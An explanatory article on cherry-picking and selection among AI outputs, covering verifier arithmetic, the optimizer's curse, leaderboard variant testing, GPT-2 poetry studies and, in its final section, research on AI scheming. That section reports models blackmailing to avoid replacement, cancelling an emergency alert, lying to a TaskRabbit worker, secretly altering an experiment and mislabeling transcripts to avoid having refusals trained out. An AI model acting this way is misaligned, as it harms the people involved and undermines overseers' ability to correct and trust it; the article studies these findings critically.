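# Human selection among AI outputs and its limits as oversight

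## What it means to select among AI outputs, and the arithmetic of doing it

Selection among AI outputs means drawing several answers from an AI model and keeping only some. The selector may be a person, a software test or a second AI model. For example, a company might pick its best AI-generated clip for a product launch, or a programmer might ask for five versions of a function and use one.

Selecting among AI outputs matters to AI safety because it might let people supervise machines more capable than themselves. Judging an answer (verification) is often easier than producing one (generation). A finished sudoku, for example, takes a minute to check and perhaps half an hour to fill in. Researchers say that tasks like this have a generator–verifier gap. If most of the work that people give to AI has such a gap, they can let the AI produce the answers and stay in control by accepting only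 those that pass inspection. Much of the research on scalable oversight, meaning methods that let weaker judges supervise stronger systems, rests on some version of this hope. How far it holds in a given case depends partly on quantities that one can count or estimate.

### Why the same request gives different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A different draw early on can change the rest of the answer. Each output produced this way is called a sample.

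A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. At zero, the software always takes the most likely token, which should produce the same answer every time, but in practice the answer often varies. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes this variation mainly to how busy the server is. Servers process many users' requests together, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so the order can affect the total. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10^20) - 10^20 as 0, but 0.1 + (10^20 - 10^20) as 0.1. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the software picks.

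### Display, use and oversight

People select for at least three purposes, and the same act of picking can serve one of them well and another badly.

A demonstration is meant to show an audience what a model can do. A superb poem from one try is very different evidence from a superb poem picked out of a thousand tries, so the audience needs to know the total number of attempts. Cherry-picking means presenting selected samples as if they were typical and leaving that number out.

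Someone who wants a good cover letter can generate four drafts and send the best one. This is called best-of-n, with n equal to four, and the discarded drafts use only computing time. The benefit depends on whether the selector can tell the drafts apart. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives an example with four candidates whose true quality is 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A perfect selector gets 0.90. An AI judge that gives all four the same top score gets about 0.74 on average, the same as picking at random.

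Oversight has a different aim, which is to keep bad outputs from taking effect. The overseer accepts or rejects what the model proposes. A slightly worse cover letter is a small loss, but a single bad action that the overseer accepts may be exactly what oversight was meant to prevent. The relevant measure is therefore the share of accepted outputs that are bad.

### Coverage: the chance that a good sample exists

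Call the share of all samples that are good the base rate, p. If the draws are independent, the chance that n samples all fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Papers on AI also call coverage pass@k, where k is the number of samples. A model that gets something right 2% of the time has a coverage of about 64% over 50 samples and about 98% over 200. So a presenter who is willing to draw enough samples can demonstrate nearly anything the model does 2% of the time, and a critic can find a bad output the same way.

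The formula applies to one request at a time. People often put in an average p over many requests, which makes the result too high. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, solves problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH on an average of 27% of tries. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would give 96% coverage. The measured coverage is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems, and more tries help very little with those.

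Coverage also doesn't measure whether anyone can find the good sample. On the same benchmark and with the same model, Iyengar shows that coverage climbs to 98% with enough samples, while a majority vote, which submits the most common answer, stays near 43%. On more than half of the problems, then, the samples included a right answer but the vote selected a wrong one.

### What a check lets through

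Suppose a check accepts a share t of the good samples and a share f of the bad ones. The second number is its false positive rate. Out of all samples, p·t are good and accepted, and (1 − p)·f are bad and accepted, so

share of accepted samples that are good = p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f)

Suppose 2% of 10,000 samples are good, and a check accepts 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Then 180 of the 200 good samples pass, along with 980 of the 9,800 bad ones, so only about 16% of the 1,160 accepted samples are good. If the false positive rate were 0.1% instead, about ten bad samples would pass, and about 95% of the accepted samples would be good.

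At a base rate of 2%, a check that is right nine times in ten on good and bad samples alike accepts more bad samples than good ones, because a tenth of the bad samples outnumbers all the good ones. Most people would probably overestimate the share of accepted samples that are good. Raising t to 100% while f stays at 10% brings that share to only 17%. A check that rejected more than half of the good samples (t = 45%) but accepted only 0.1% of the bad ones would bring it to 90%. When successes are rare, then, a check's quality depends almost entirely on its false positive rate, and what counts as a low rate depends on p. With p at 2% and t at 90%, f has to fall below about 1.8% before even half of the accepted samples are good.

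Could one make up for a poor check by drawing more? Suppose the selector keeps drawing until something passes. Write a = p·t for the chance that a given draw is good and accepted, and s for the chance that it is accepted at all. The process ends with a good sample on the first draw with probability a, on the second with probability (1 − s)·a, on the third with probability (1 − s)²·a, and so on. The sum of the series is a/s, which is the formula above. Persistence raises the chance of getting an answer and leaves the trustworthiness of that answer where it was. Iyengar calls a/s the precision ceiling and gives the version for a fixed number of draws, (a/s)·(1 − (1 − s)^n). With the numbers from the example, it yields the following chances of ending up with a good sample:

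| Draws allowed | Perfect check (coverage) | f = 0.1% | f = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 16.5% | 11.0% |
| 50 | 63.6% | 58.5% | 15.5% |
| 200 | 98.2% | 92.8% | 15.5% |

Here too, the base rate has to be the one for the specific request. If half of all requests have a base rate of 4% and the other half are ones the model cannot fulfil, the average is still 2%, and a single draw that passes the strict check is still good about 95% of the time. But a selector who keeps drawing until something passes will eventually accept a bad output on each impossible request, after a thousand draws on average, so only about 49% of the final answers are good. Giving up after 100 draws brings the share of good answers among those accepted back to about 89%, because a long run of rejections is evidence that the next acceptance will be a mistake.

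Checking twice would work well if the two checks erred independently, but they often don't. Iyengar took 11,015 wrong answers to problems from MATH-500, a subset of the MATH benchmark, and found that at least six of eight AI judges accepted a third of them. Replacing one judge's verdict with a majority of nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers slightly, from 50.7% to 53.4%. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the same change cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and improved the results. Extra checks can therefore help, but one has to measure whether they do. Human raters and software tests also have false positive rates well above one in a thousand in the settings where researchers have measured them.

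### The optimizer's curse

Many selectors score each sample instead of passing or failing it, and keep the one with the highest score. This is a proxy score, a measurable stand-in for quality that can differ from it. Suppose each score is the sample's true quality plus an error, and that quality and error are independent and each follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation 1. If someone draws 100 samples and keeps the top scorer, how good is that sample likely to be?

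The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 2.51 on average. Cook (2026), in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, puts the expected distance between the largest and the smallest at 5.015, and by symmetry the maximum is half of that. The scores here spread more widely than quality alone, because the variances of quality and error add up to 2, so their standard deviation is √2. The winner's expected score is therefore 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.55. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread, so on average each accounts for half of any given score, and the winner's expected quality is about 1.77. In general,

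expected quality of the winner = expected top score × (variance of quality / variance of score)

The winner's quality of 1.77 standard deviations above the mean is better than about 96% of all samples. Its score overstates that quality by another 1.77, and a selector without error would have found a sample at 2.51. With only ten samples, the winner's score is 2.18 and its quality is 1.09, so drawing more samples improves the winner but also increases the overstatement.

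Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, writing about business decisions in which an analyst estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen option will on average be worth less than its estimate. In their illustration, which the EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* entry reproduces, three options are all worth exactly zero and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, all of it error. Errors average to zero across all the options, but an option with an error in its favor is more likely to be chosen, so the errors of chosen options average above zero. The gap shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, a finding that Smith and Winkler kept in their 2007 correction to the paper's simulated figures.

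The original paper proposes a Bayesian remedy. Each estimate is combined with prior knowledge of how such options usually turn out, which lowers high estimates. In the example with 100 samples, this halves every score. The same sample still ranks first, but its estimated value falls from 3.55 to about 1.8.

The winner's curse can occur with only one candidate if that candidate is kept only when it passes a set mark. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studies set-ups in which a language model proposes changes to a system and the system keeps those that measure better. If a change makes things worse by one unit and the measurement has a noise of one unit, the change will look like an improvement about 16% of the time. In those cases the measurement is too high by 1.53 units on average, so the recorded result is a gain of about half a unit when the true effect was a loss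 of one.

All of this assumes that large errors are very rare. Selection can lose its entire benefit if errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are uncommon but not vanishingly rare (the probability of exceeding a level falls more slowly than any exponential). In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) analyze how the expected quality of samples scoring above a threshold changes as the threshold rises. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, expected quality falls back to the average of all samples, because a very high score is far more likely to come from an extreme error than from exceptional quality. If instead the tail of the error falls off fast enough, as a normal distribution's does, and quality has no upper limit, expected quality keeps rising.

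As a simplified example, suppose one sample in a thousand triggers a bug in the scoring software and gets an enormous score regardless of its quality. Among 100 samples, the chance that at least one triggers the bug is under 10%, so best-of-n works nearly as well as it would without the bug. Among 5,000, the chance is over 99%, and the winner is almost always an ordinary sample that happened to trigger the bug.

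Kwa and colleagues tested whether real scorers behave like this, using one small and one medium-sized reward model (an AI model trained to predict human ratings). The scores mostly looked normally distributed, though one test was ambiguous, which is mildly reassuring about those two models. They also note that the independence their favorable result requires seems to fail in practice.

### A leaderboard and its private entries

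The best-known public ranking of chatbots shows the curse, though its size there is disputed. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, visitors type a request, see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers tested many private variants there and published only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 before releasing its Llama 4 models, or 43 counting the separate leaderboard for vision. The paper's conference version adds that only one of the 27 became public, in second place.

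It is less clear how much such picking raises a model's score. Singh and colleagues simulated it and reported inconsistent gains, about 50 points from 20 variants in the text but about 100 points from 10 in the summary of the same section. In their live trials, two identical copies of one model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between, and two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. Arena replied that the simulation's spread was an arbitrary choice and that the identical copies differed by no more than expected noise. It estimated the boost at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes come in. It also said that helping developers find their best model is good.

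The arithmetic supports part of each side's case. A developer who picks the highest-scoring of 27 differing variants gets a better model and an inflated score. New votes cast after the choice are unaffected by the earlier luck, so they gradually remove the inflation. Until then, the published score is too high, and a rival who entered only one model doesn't get the same advantage. The objection about noise is weaker than it seems, because a developer with many entries can pick one whose score was raised by noise.

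Some of the rules have since changed. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the policy dated 30 April 2026, marks a score based on pre-release votes as preliminary until enough new votes have accumulated. A developer who shows a model on the site early must confirm in writing that the released version will be identical. A later text of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps both rules, and it still lets developers test several variants and receive those results privately. The rules now address inflated scores, but they don't require the permanent publication of every score that Singh and colleagues had asked for, so the number of variants tested remains hidden. Arena also has a growing business with the companies it ranks. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported that paid evaluation was bringing in revenue at a rate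 of $100 million a year. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) finds that statistical correction reduces the inflation of winning scores, but that nearly tied models remain hard to rank.

### Three questions for every case

The denominator should include everything that somebody could have shown but didn't, which may include earlier versions of the model, reworded requests and whole problems that someone quietly dropped. Without that count, a reader can conclude from a success only that the success rate p is above zero.

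How well a selector works depends on its false positive rate relative to the base rate, and both vary with the task and the model, so an overall accuracy figure is not enough to judge it. Iyengar tested Weaver, a scoring system that combines many weak judges, by submitting the answer it scored highest. This gave 86–93% correct on MATH-500 but about 43% on GPQA, which was worse than asking one AI judge once. A selector's error rate also depends on which model generated the answers. With a fixed pass mark, 16 of 19 reward models accepted wrong answers from a larger Llama model more often than wrong answers from a smaller one, and the difference disappeared only when Iyengar reset the pass mark for each model.

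The formulas assume a fixed model whose outputs are unaffected by the check, but developers commonly train models on the verdicts of the same kind of judge that later inspects them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for example, trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. The Llama 4 entry on the leaderboard was a mild case. In an April 2025 statement that Willison (2025) quotes, the leaderboard's operator said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a version customized for human preference. Collecting new votes doesn't fix this, because the new voters share the tastes of the old ones. Such training can make good answers more common, but it can also make bad answers more likely to pass. If it left the base rate at 2% and raised the false positive rate from 0.1% to 10%, the share of good samples among the accepted ones would drop from 95% to 16%, even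 though the check had not changed.

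## GPT-2 poems: picked by hand or drawn at random

GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, was one of the first language models to win wide public attention for its writing. OpenAI initially released only a much smaller version, so outsiders had to judge the full model by the samples OpenAI published. OpenAI had hand-picked the samples in its announcement.

### What the early demonstrations disclosed

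The best-known GPT-2 sample appeared in OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019). It continues a two-sentence prompt about scientists who discover English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, and OpenAI labelled it "machine-written, 10 tries". In a footnote, the company acknowledged "some meta-cherry-picking" because it had also chosen which samples to display, but it thought them fairly representative. OpenAI wrote that it usually took a few tries to get a good sample. About half of the samples on familiar topics such as Brexit were reasonable, while results on technical topics were worse. Failures included stories with fires burning under water.

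By reporting "10 tries", OpenAI disclosed more than most demonstrations did, but the count says little about how often the model succeeded. If OpenAI kept drawing until it got a good story and succeeded on the tenth try, the success rate for that prompt could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.3% and 34%. A success rate of one half is unlikely under this reading, because nine failures in a row would then happen once in 512 times. If OpenAI instead drew ten and took the best, several of the other nine may have been good too. The count also leaves out any prompts that OpenAI tried and dropped. The company published some unselected samples from the full model elsewhere at the time, and in May 2019 it added a far larger set, with about 250,000 outputs for each model and setting.

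In December 2019 *The Economist* printed an interview with GPT-2 and called the answers "unedited". The journalist, Tom Standage, explained in a post linked at the foot of the interview that he had GPT-2 generate five answers to each question and used the most coherent, interesting or amusing one. Mind Matters' *Did the Economist Really “Interview” an AI?* (2020) quotes both statements and calls the presentation dishonest. In The Gradient's *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, the scientist Gary Marcus complained that the other four answers to each question went unpublished, and concluded that the coherence came from the reporter, not the system.

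Marcus was right about the count, but his conclusion goes too far. Standage did not change the wording of the answers, so any coherence within an answer came from GPT-2. Five answers per question is also a small number to choose from. In a ten-question interview, about 42% of all answers would have to be printable for an even chance of finding at least one printable answer to every question. Standage's selection produced the unbroken run of printable answers. Without selection, a model with that success rate would give ten printable answers in a row about once in 6,000 interviews.

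In September 2020, *The Guardian* published an essay by GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, under a headline saying that a robot had written the entire article. In a note below the text, quoted by Mind Matters (2020), the editors disclosed that GPT-3 had produced eight essays and that they had taken the best parts of each, cut lines and paragraphs, and rearranged some of them. The Next Web's *The Guardian’s GPT-3-generated article is everything wrong with AI media hype* (2020) objected the same day that this note undermined the headline. Amana Fontanella-Khan, the opinion editor who commissioned the piece, was unapologetic. She was "totally blown away" when she first read GPT-3's response, according to *Guardian opinion editor was ‘blown away’ by AI-written comment piece* (Tobitt, 2020).

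The editors argued in their note that this was ordinary editing and took less time than editing many human op-eds. That is a fair defence of GPT-3 as a writing aid. But the essay is much weaker evidence of what GPT-3 could write by itself than "eight outputs" suggests, because the editors chose passages rather than whole essays. If an essay has ten passages and an editor can take each from any of eight drafts, there are over a billion possible essays. The editors said they could have run one of the eight whole, which would have been a better test.

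### The same outputs with and without a selector

*Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou* (Köbis and Mossink, 2020) tested experimentally how readers would respond to unselected samples, which none of these demonstrations did.

In their first study, 30 online participants each wrote a short poem from two given opening lines, competing for a €2 prize. The researchers further trained a medium-sized GPT-2 on the work of professional poets, gave it the same opening lines, and selected ten of its poems. Judges then read ten pairs, each with one human and one GPT-2 poem, and could earn €0.50 for correctly identifying which was GPT-2's. They were right 50.2% of the time, no better than chance.

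The researchers selected GPT-2's poems more strictly than the human poems, so this result does not by itself show that GPT-2 wrote poems as convincingly as amateurs did. They drew the human poems at random from those that followed some basic rules. GPT-2's poems also had to show at least one poetic feature, such as rhyme or alliteration, and the researchers then chose among them.

The second study tested how much that choice mattered. Köbis and Mossink replaced the amateur poets with professionals, including Maya Angelou and Hermann Hesse, and used the full GPT-2. They gave the model the first two lines of each professional poem, and it produced several poems. One group of judges saw the poem the two researchers had chosen as the best by vote, while another saw one drawn at random from the same outputs. The judges in each group said whether they liked the professional's poem or GPT-2's more.

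| Average over ten rounds | GPT-2 poem picked by the researchers | GPT-2 poem drawn at random |
|---|---|---|
| Human poem correctly identified (185 judges) | 5.37 | 6.55 |
| Human poem preferred (384 judges) | 6.23 | 6.69 |

One sentence in the paper swaps the names of the two conditions, but its figures and its conclusions agree with the table.

The gap of 1.18 rounds in the first row is well supported, with a 95% interval of about 0.6 to 1.7 rounds, calculated from the reported spread of the scores. The evidence that nobody could detect the picked poems is weaker. The score of 5.37 is slightly above chance, and the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.07). Köbis and Mossink's Bayesian test favored pure guessing by a factor of only 1.8.

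If judges either recognised the machine's poem or guessed, the scores imply that they recognised it in about 31% of pairs when the poem was chosen at random and about 7% when the researchers chose it. Selection therefore removed roughly three quarters of the recognisable cases. But even with random choice, judges failed to recognise the GPT-2 poem in about two thirds of pairs, so the poems' success was partly due to the model itself.

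Selecting poems by hand had less effect on which poems judges preferred than on whether they could identify the machine's. It reduced the human poets' lead over an even split by about a quarter, from 1.69 rounds to 1.23. Telling judges which poem was the machine's made no measurable difference here, although such labels do sway people in other experiments. In reviewing this literature, *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (Marklová, Vinš and colleagues, 2025) describes the effects of human involvement in the study as small, which fits the preference result better than the detection result.

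Detection moved more, which is a little odd because the researchers were picking the best poem, not the most human-looking one. A likely reason is that readers treat quality as a sign of a human author. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 230 people rated poems before guessing who had written them. Each extra point on a seven-point scale went with a chance 11.5 percentage points higher that the reader would call the poem human, whoever had written it. Because this links a reader's rating to that same reader's guess, it helps a selector only to the extent that other readers share the selector's taste.

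Köbis and Mossink do not state in the paper how many outputs they chose from. GPT-2 wrote convincing poems fairly often if they picked each one from five outputs, but such poems may have been very rare if they picked each from five hundred. The experiment therefore shows that selection changed the judges' verdict, but not how much selection was needed to change it.

### The cherry pick ratio

Kory Mathewson, an AI researcher, proposed reporting a "cherry pick ratio", which compares how much a system generated with how much of it people kept. The ratio is ten to one for the unicorn story and five to one for the *Economist* interview. Reporting it takes almost no effort, and printing "best of five" beside the *Economist*'s answers would have kept readers from misunderstanding "unedited".

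The poetry experiment also shows a weakness in the ratio as a measure. Both conditions of the second study had the same ratio, because each took one poem per pair from the same pool. Someone who draws one poem out of ten at random discards nine, just as a careful reader does. The ratio is therefore informative only if we also know how the person chose. It also depends on the unit of selection. The *Guardian* editors, working from eight drafts for one essay, had far more freedom than someone choosing among ten finished stories, even though their ratio was lower.

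### From one good answer to general ability

A reader who knows how many samples were discarded must still decide what a good poem implies about the rest of the model's behavior. We can reasonably infer a lot about a person from success at something hard. Suppose that 80% of strong students and 10% of weak ones can solve a problem. If a student is equally likely to be strong or weak, solving it raises the probability that they are strong from 50% to 89%. If 98% of strong students and 80% of weak ones can solve the problem, solving it raises the probability only to 55%.

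*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) tested whether people reason about machines in the same way. The study used 414 multiple-choice mathematics problems from an international school test and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the average person, but its success did not correlate with how difficult people found the problems.

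Dreyfuss and Raux then paid participants for accurate predictions. A group of 222 predicted how a randomly chosen person would perform, and a group of 911 predicted how ChatGPT would. Each participant estimated the chance of success on one problem, learned whether the person or ChatGPT had solved a different problem, and then revised the estimate. Participants expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that people find hard. Their predictions for ChatGPT fell with difficulty about half as steeply as their predictions for people (0.32 against 0.65), but accurate predictions would not have fallen at all. They also raised their estimates more after a success on a hard problem than on an easy one, and lowered them more after a failure on an easy problem than on a hard one. The researchers call this human projection.

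More evidence did not reliably correct this. In another experiment, participants assigned 60 problems one at a time to a human or an AI and saw each result. The AI solved 66% of both the easy and the hard problems, while people solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best policy was to give the AI only the hard ones. At the end, 34% of participants gave the AI every problem when it had a name and a chatty manner, compared with 15% when it was presented as a neutral "black box".

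Projection also occurs outside mathematics. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents real mistakes by a parenting-advice chatbot. The answers were equally useless, but some were mistakes a person might make, such as explaining where to install a car seat when the parent had asked which brand to buy. Of the parents who saw these more human mistakes, 49% chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who saw stranger ones.

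Because of this habit, a showcase pushes readers towards overrating the model in two ways. It displays a success at something people find hard, such as a story with a style of its own, and it leaves out the blunders that people would take as proof of incompetence. GPT-2 made many such blunders. When Marcus prompted it with two trophies on a table and then one more, it gave the total as five, which a reader who had seen only the unicorn story would hardly have expected. The participants in these experiments saw individual results, not showcases, so nobody has measured the combined effect here.

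### Newer models without the picking

Poems by later models can pass as human without anyone selecting the best ones. Marklová and colleagues gave GPT-4.5 the first part of each of 16 published Czech poems, asked for one more stanza, and used the output unchanged because they wanted to test the sort of text that people post online with minimal effort. The 126 Czech speakers who tried to tell these stanzas from the poets' own were right 45.8% of the time. The same paper reports a similar figure, 46.6%, from an English-language experiment by Porter and Machery (2024), in which non-experts tried to distinguish GPT-3.5 poems from human ones.

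Part of the drop from GPT-2's 65.5% comes from the format, since Köbis and Mossink's judges compared two poems side by side and the Czech readers judged one stanza at a time. This effect is probably modest, because under the standard model of such tasks (signal detection theory), 65.5% on pairs corresponds to about 61% on single poems. The readers, the languages and the human poems also differed, so the comparison is rough, but it clearly suggests that the models improved.

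A 2026 test gives a similar result, though with more human help. In *Creating a digital poet*, Tohar, Hayat and Leshem (2026) spent seven months coaching GPT-4 in Hebrew poetry, with a critique and a revision in each session. They then had it write 30 poems and selected 20 to avoid near-duplicates and cover more topics, but lost two of those to recording problems. Fifty humanities students and graduates each judged three of the remaining poems and three by established poets. They judged the poets' work to be human-written 54% of the time and GPT-4's 52% of the time.

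The selection in that study is too mild to explain the result. Keeping 20 of 30 poems can raise the share of convincing ones by at most half, even if the selector judges perfectly and uses no other criterion. The seven months of coaching are harder to rule out as an explanation, because they may have improved every poem the model wrote afterwards. The sample was also small, so the gap between 54% and 52% has a margin of error of more than ten points either way, and the readers may have had a slight ability to tell the difference.

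As models improve, picking can add less, at least on a fixed task. If one poem in five passes as human, a perfect selector who draws five finds a passing poem 67% of the time, which overstates the model by 47 points. If nine in ten pass, the overstatement can't exceed ten points. Picking can still help when the standard is stricter than passing as human. In a Japanese haiku experiment that Marklová and colleagues summarise, readers could not tell AI haiku from human ones, but they rated AI haiku with human intervention the most beautiful. Selected examples can also still mislead badly where success is rare, as it has been with open problems in mathematics, where many failed attempts go unreported.

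## Transcripts of AI misbehaviour: picking the worst sample

Picking a model's worst outputs makes it look more dangerous than it is, just as picking its best makes it look more capable. Safety researchers often look for the worst outputs to find failures before users do. Some of their most alarming findings concern scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. In July 2025, twelve researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, argued that much of this evidence was too weak to show whether current models scheme.

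### The comparison with ape language

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. When the chimpanzee Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and feats like this persuaded many researchers that apes could combine words into new meanings. The researchers noted the impressive combinations without working out how often they would arise by chance. Herbert Terrace, a psychologist who had hoped for the same success with a chimpanzee named Nim, then documented every interaction between Nim and the trainers. He found that the trainers had unconsciously cued the signs. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated requests for an orange.

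The best-known anecdote about AI deception comes from OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4. The model reportedly tried to hire a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out, and claimed to be blind. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the browser for the model. OpenAI did not publish the prompts or the transcript, so outsiders can't tell whether the researcher also hinted at the lie.

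The critics also find that many studies lack control conditions. In one experiment, models gave wrong answers to dangerous questions after being told to, which may only show that models follow instructions. In another, on cheating at chess, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, which the critics accept as cheating. But the study's definition of a hack also included unexpected moves, which could simply be bad chess.

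A related complaint is that the field has no agreed theory of what would count as scheming. A model told to recommend one dessert, and then told that another is better, may waver between the two. Summerfield and colleagues think that many experiments on resisting shutdown have the same structure, with a more menacing story. They also object to words such as "pretending", because a model can play many roles, as an actor can play a gangster. This criticism seems the weakest. Deception means misleading someone while holding an accurate picture of the facts, so researchers can hardly study it without describing what a model represents as true. The critics concede that such language is often hard to avoid.

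### A blackmail study that reported rates

One study they criticise is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). It grew out of a test described in the Claude 4 system card, the developer's published report on the model's abilities and risks. In the passage Willison quotes from the card, the model had access to emails implying that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Anthropic then tested 16 models from several companies. Fortune (2025) reported blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. In a more extreme scenario, models could cause an executive's death by cancelling an emergency alert.

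These rates answer the objection that the evidence is anecdotal, at least in this scenario, because the misbehaviour was common enough to find without searching thousands of runs. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. With 100 runs per model, for example, a measured rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way.

Reporting the rates does not address the complaint that the scenarios are contrived. In Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, described how the team built the test. If a model decided to email the CEO, the researchers told it in the prompt that the CEO was on a plane. They kept removing such options until the harmful one was the best way left to reach the goal. Lynch defends the test by arguing that the model could always have accepted being replaced.

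That is a fair defence of the claim that the models chose blackmail without being told to. But the researchers had selected among scenarios, even if they did not select among the outputs of the final one. The 96% is a percentage of the runs of that final version, and it leaves out the earlier versions in which models found something harmless to do. Estimating how often blackmail would happen in ordinary use also requires knowing how often such situations arise. If one use in ten million resembled the scenario and a model blackmailed someone in 80% of those, there would be one case per 12.5 million uses.

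Later work at Anthropic partly supports the critics' comparison with acting. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think that Claude treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and reverted to how AI systems behave in the fiction it was trained on. In a related test, misbehaviour was considerably more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This explanation makes the behaviour easier to understand, but the behaviour can still do harm, because a model acting out a story can send a real threat if it is connected to a real email account.

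### How researchers replied

Lynch told Transformer that the aim was to educate people with a demonstration "as shockingly harmful as possible". Another member of Anthropic's alignment team said the point was to have something "visceral" to describe to policymakers (quoted in Willison, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who also worked on the study, replied that Anthropic had stated prominently that the results came from stress-testing and did not represent normal use. He added that researchers are not necessarily to blame when others misread their results.

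Ryan Greenblatt of the non-profit Redwood Research thought the critics had lumped good studies in with bad ones. Greenblatt's own 2024 experiment compared how models behaved when they had and had not been led to expect retraining, a control that Summerfield and colleagues praised. Sören Mindermann, who also co-wrote the blackmail study, said the criticisms apply more selectively than a quick reading suggests, and that because models change fast, researchers need quick exploration as well as rigorous experiments. José Orallo, an AI researcher at Cambridge, sided more with the critics, saying that for safety, researchers should ask how likely a behaviour is, what makes it likelier and what mechanism produces it.

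Separating the claim that a behaviour can occur from the claim that it is common resolves much of this disagreement. A single genuine transcript, with its full prompt, proves that a model can blackmail someone in that situation and refutes any assurance that it never does, however many other runs contained no blackmail. The demonstrations for policymakers were sound evidence that the behaviour can occur. A claim about how common blackmail is requires a rate across a known number of runs, in situations that resemble those the model will meet in use. The 96% figure is such a rate, but the situations tested do not resemble those the model will meet in use, so it is easy to mistake for a general tendency.

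Summerfield and colleagues argue that high stakes do not justify a lower standard of evidence, because the importance of an outcome should not change one's assessment of the facts. That seems right, though high stakes can still justify precautions against something improbable.

Anthropic's follow-up study handles the distinction better. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, ran each scenario 20 times per model, reported 95% intervals and published the transcripts. One co-author works at the institute that published the criticism. In one scenario, an AI research agent objects to an experiment at the lab where it works. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, Kimi K2.6 did so in one, and the other ten models did so in none of their 200 combined runs. With only 20 runs per model, the intervals are wide. Gemini's spans about 34%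 to 74%, and a model with no cases in 20 could still have a true rate of up to about 16%.

Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking the models by these rates because they refined the scenario mainly against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Other models might fail in a version nobody looked for.

The same study includes the kind of control the critics wanted. AI judges had to label transcripts in which a model had refused an operator's instruction, so "non-compliant" was always the correct label. When told that this label would be used to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74% of calls. The rate was 3% when it was told that the "compliant" label would be used that way instead. The transcripts were identical, so the stated consequence must have caused the difference. *SchemeArena* (2026) applies this approach more widely. It varies conditions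 one at a time, and tests separately whether agents scheme voluntarily and whether they can scheme with guidance.

### Rare behaviour at large scale

A very rare behaviour can still matter if enough people use the model. Suppose a model does something harmful once in a million uses. By the coverage formula, ten million uses have a more than 99.99% chance of including at least one case, and they include ten on average. A test of 1,000 samples has only about a 0.1% chance of including one.

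If those 1,000 samples are all clean, a developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate of misbehaviour is below about 0.3%, since a model with that rate would still produce 1,000 clean samples in a row about 5% of the time. A rate just under this limit would produce nearly 30,000 cases in ten million uses. Lowering the limit to one in a million would require about three million clean samples.

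In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from a small test by measuring each request's elicitation probability, which is the chance that it produces the harmful behaviour. One can estimate this by sampling many answers to the same request, or calculate the chance of a specific harmful answer directly from the model's token probabilities. A request that doesn't produce the behaviour when tried once may still have a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so.

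They then look at how the worst request gets worse as the number of requests grows. They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and assume that among the most dangerous requests this score rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random draws. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of requests.

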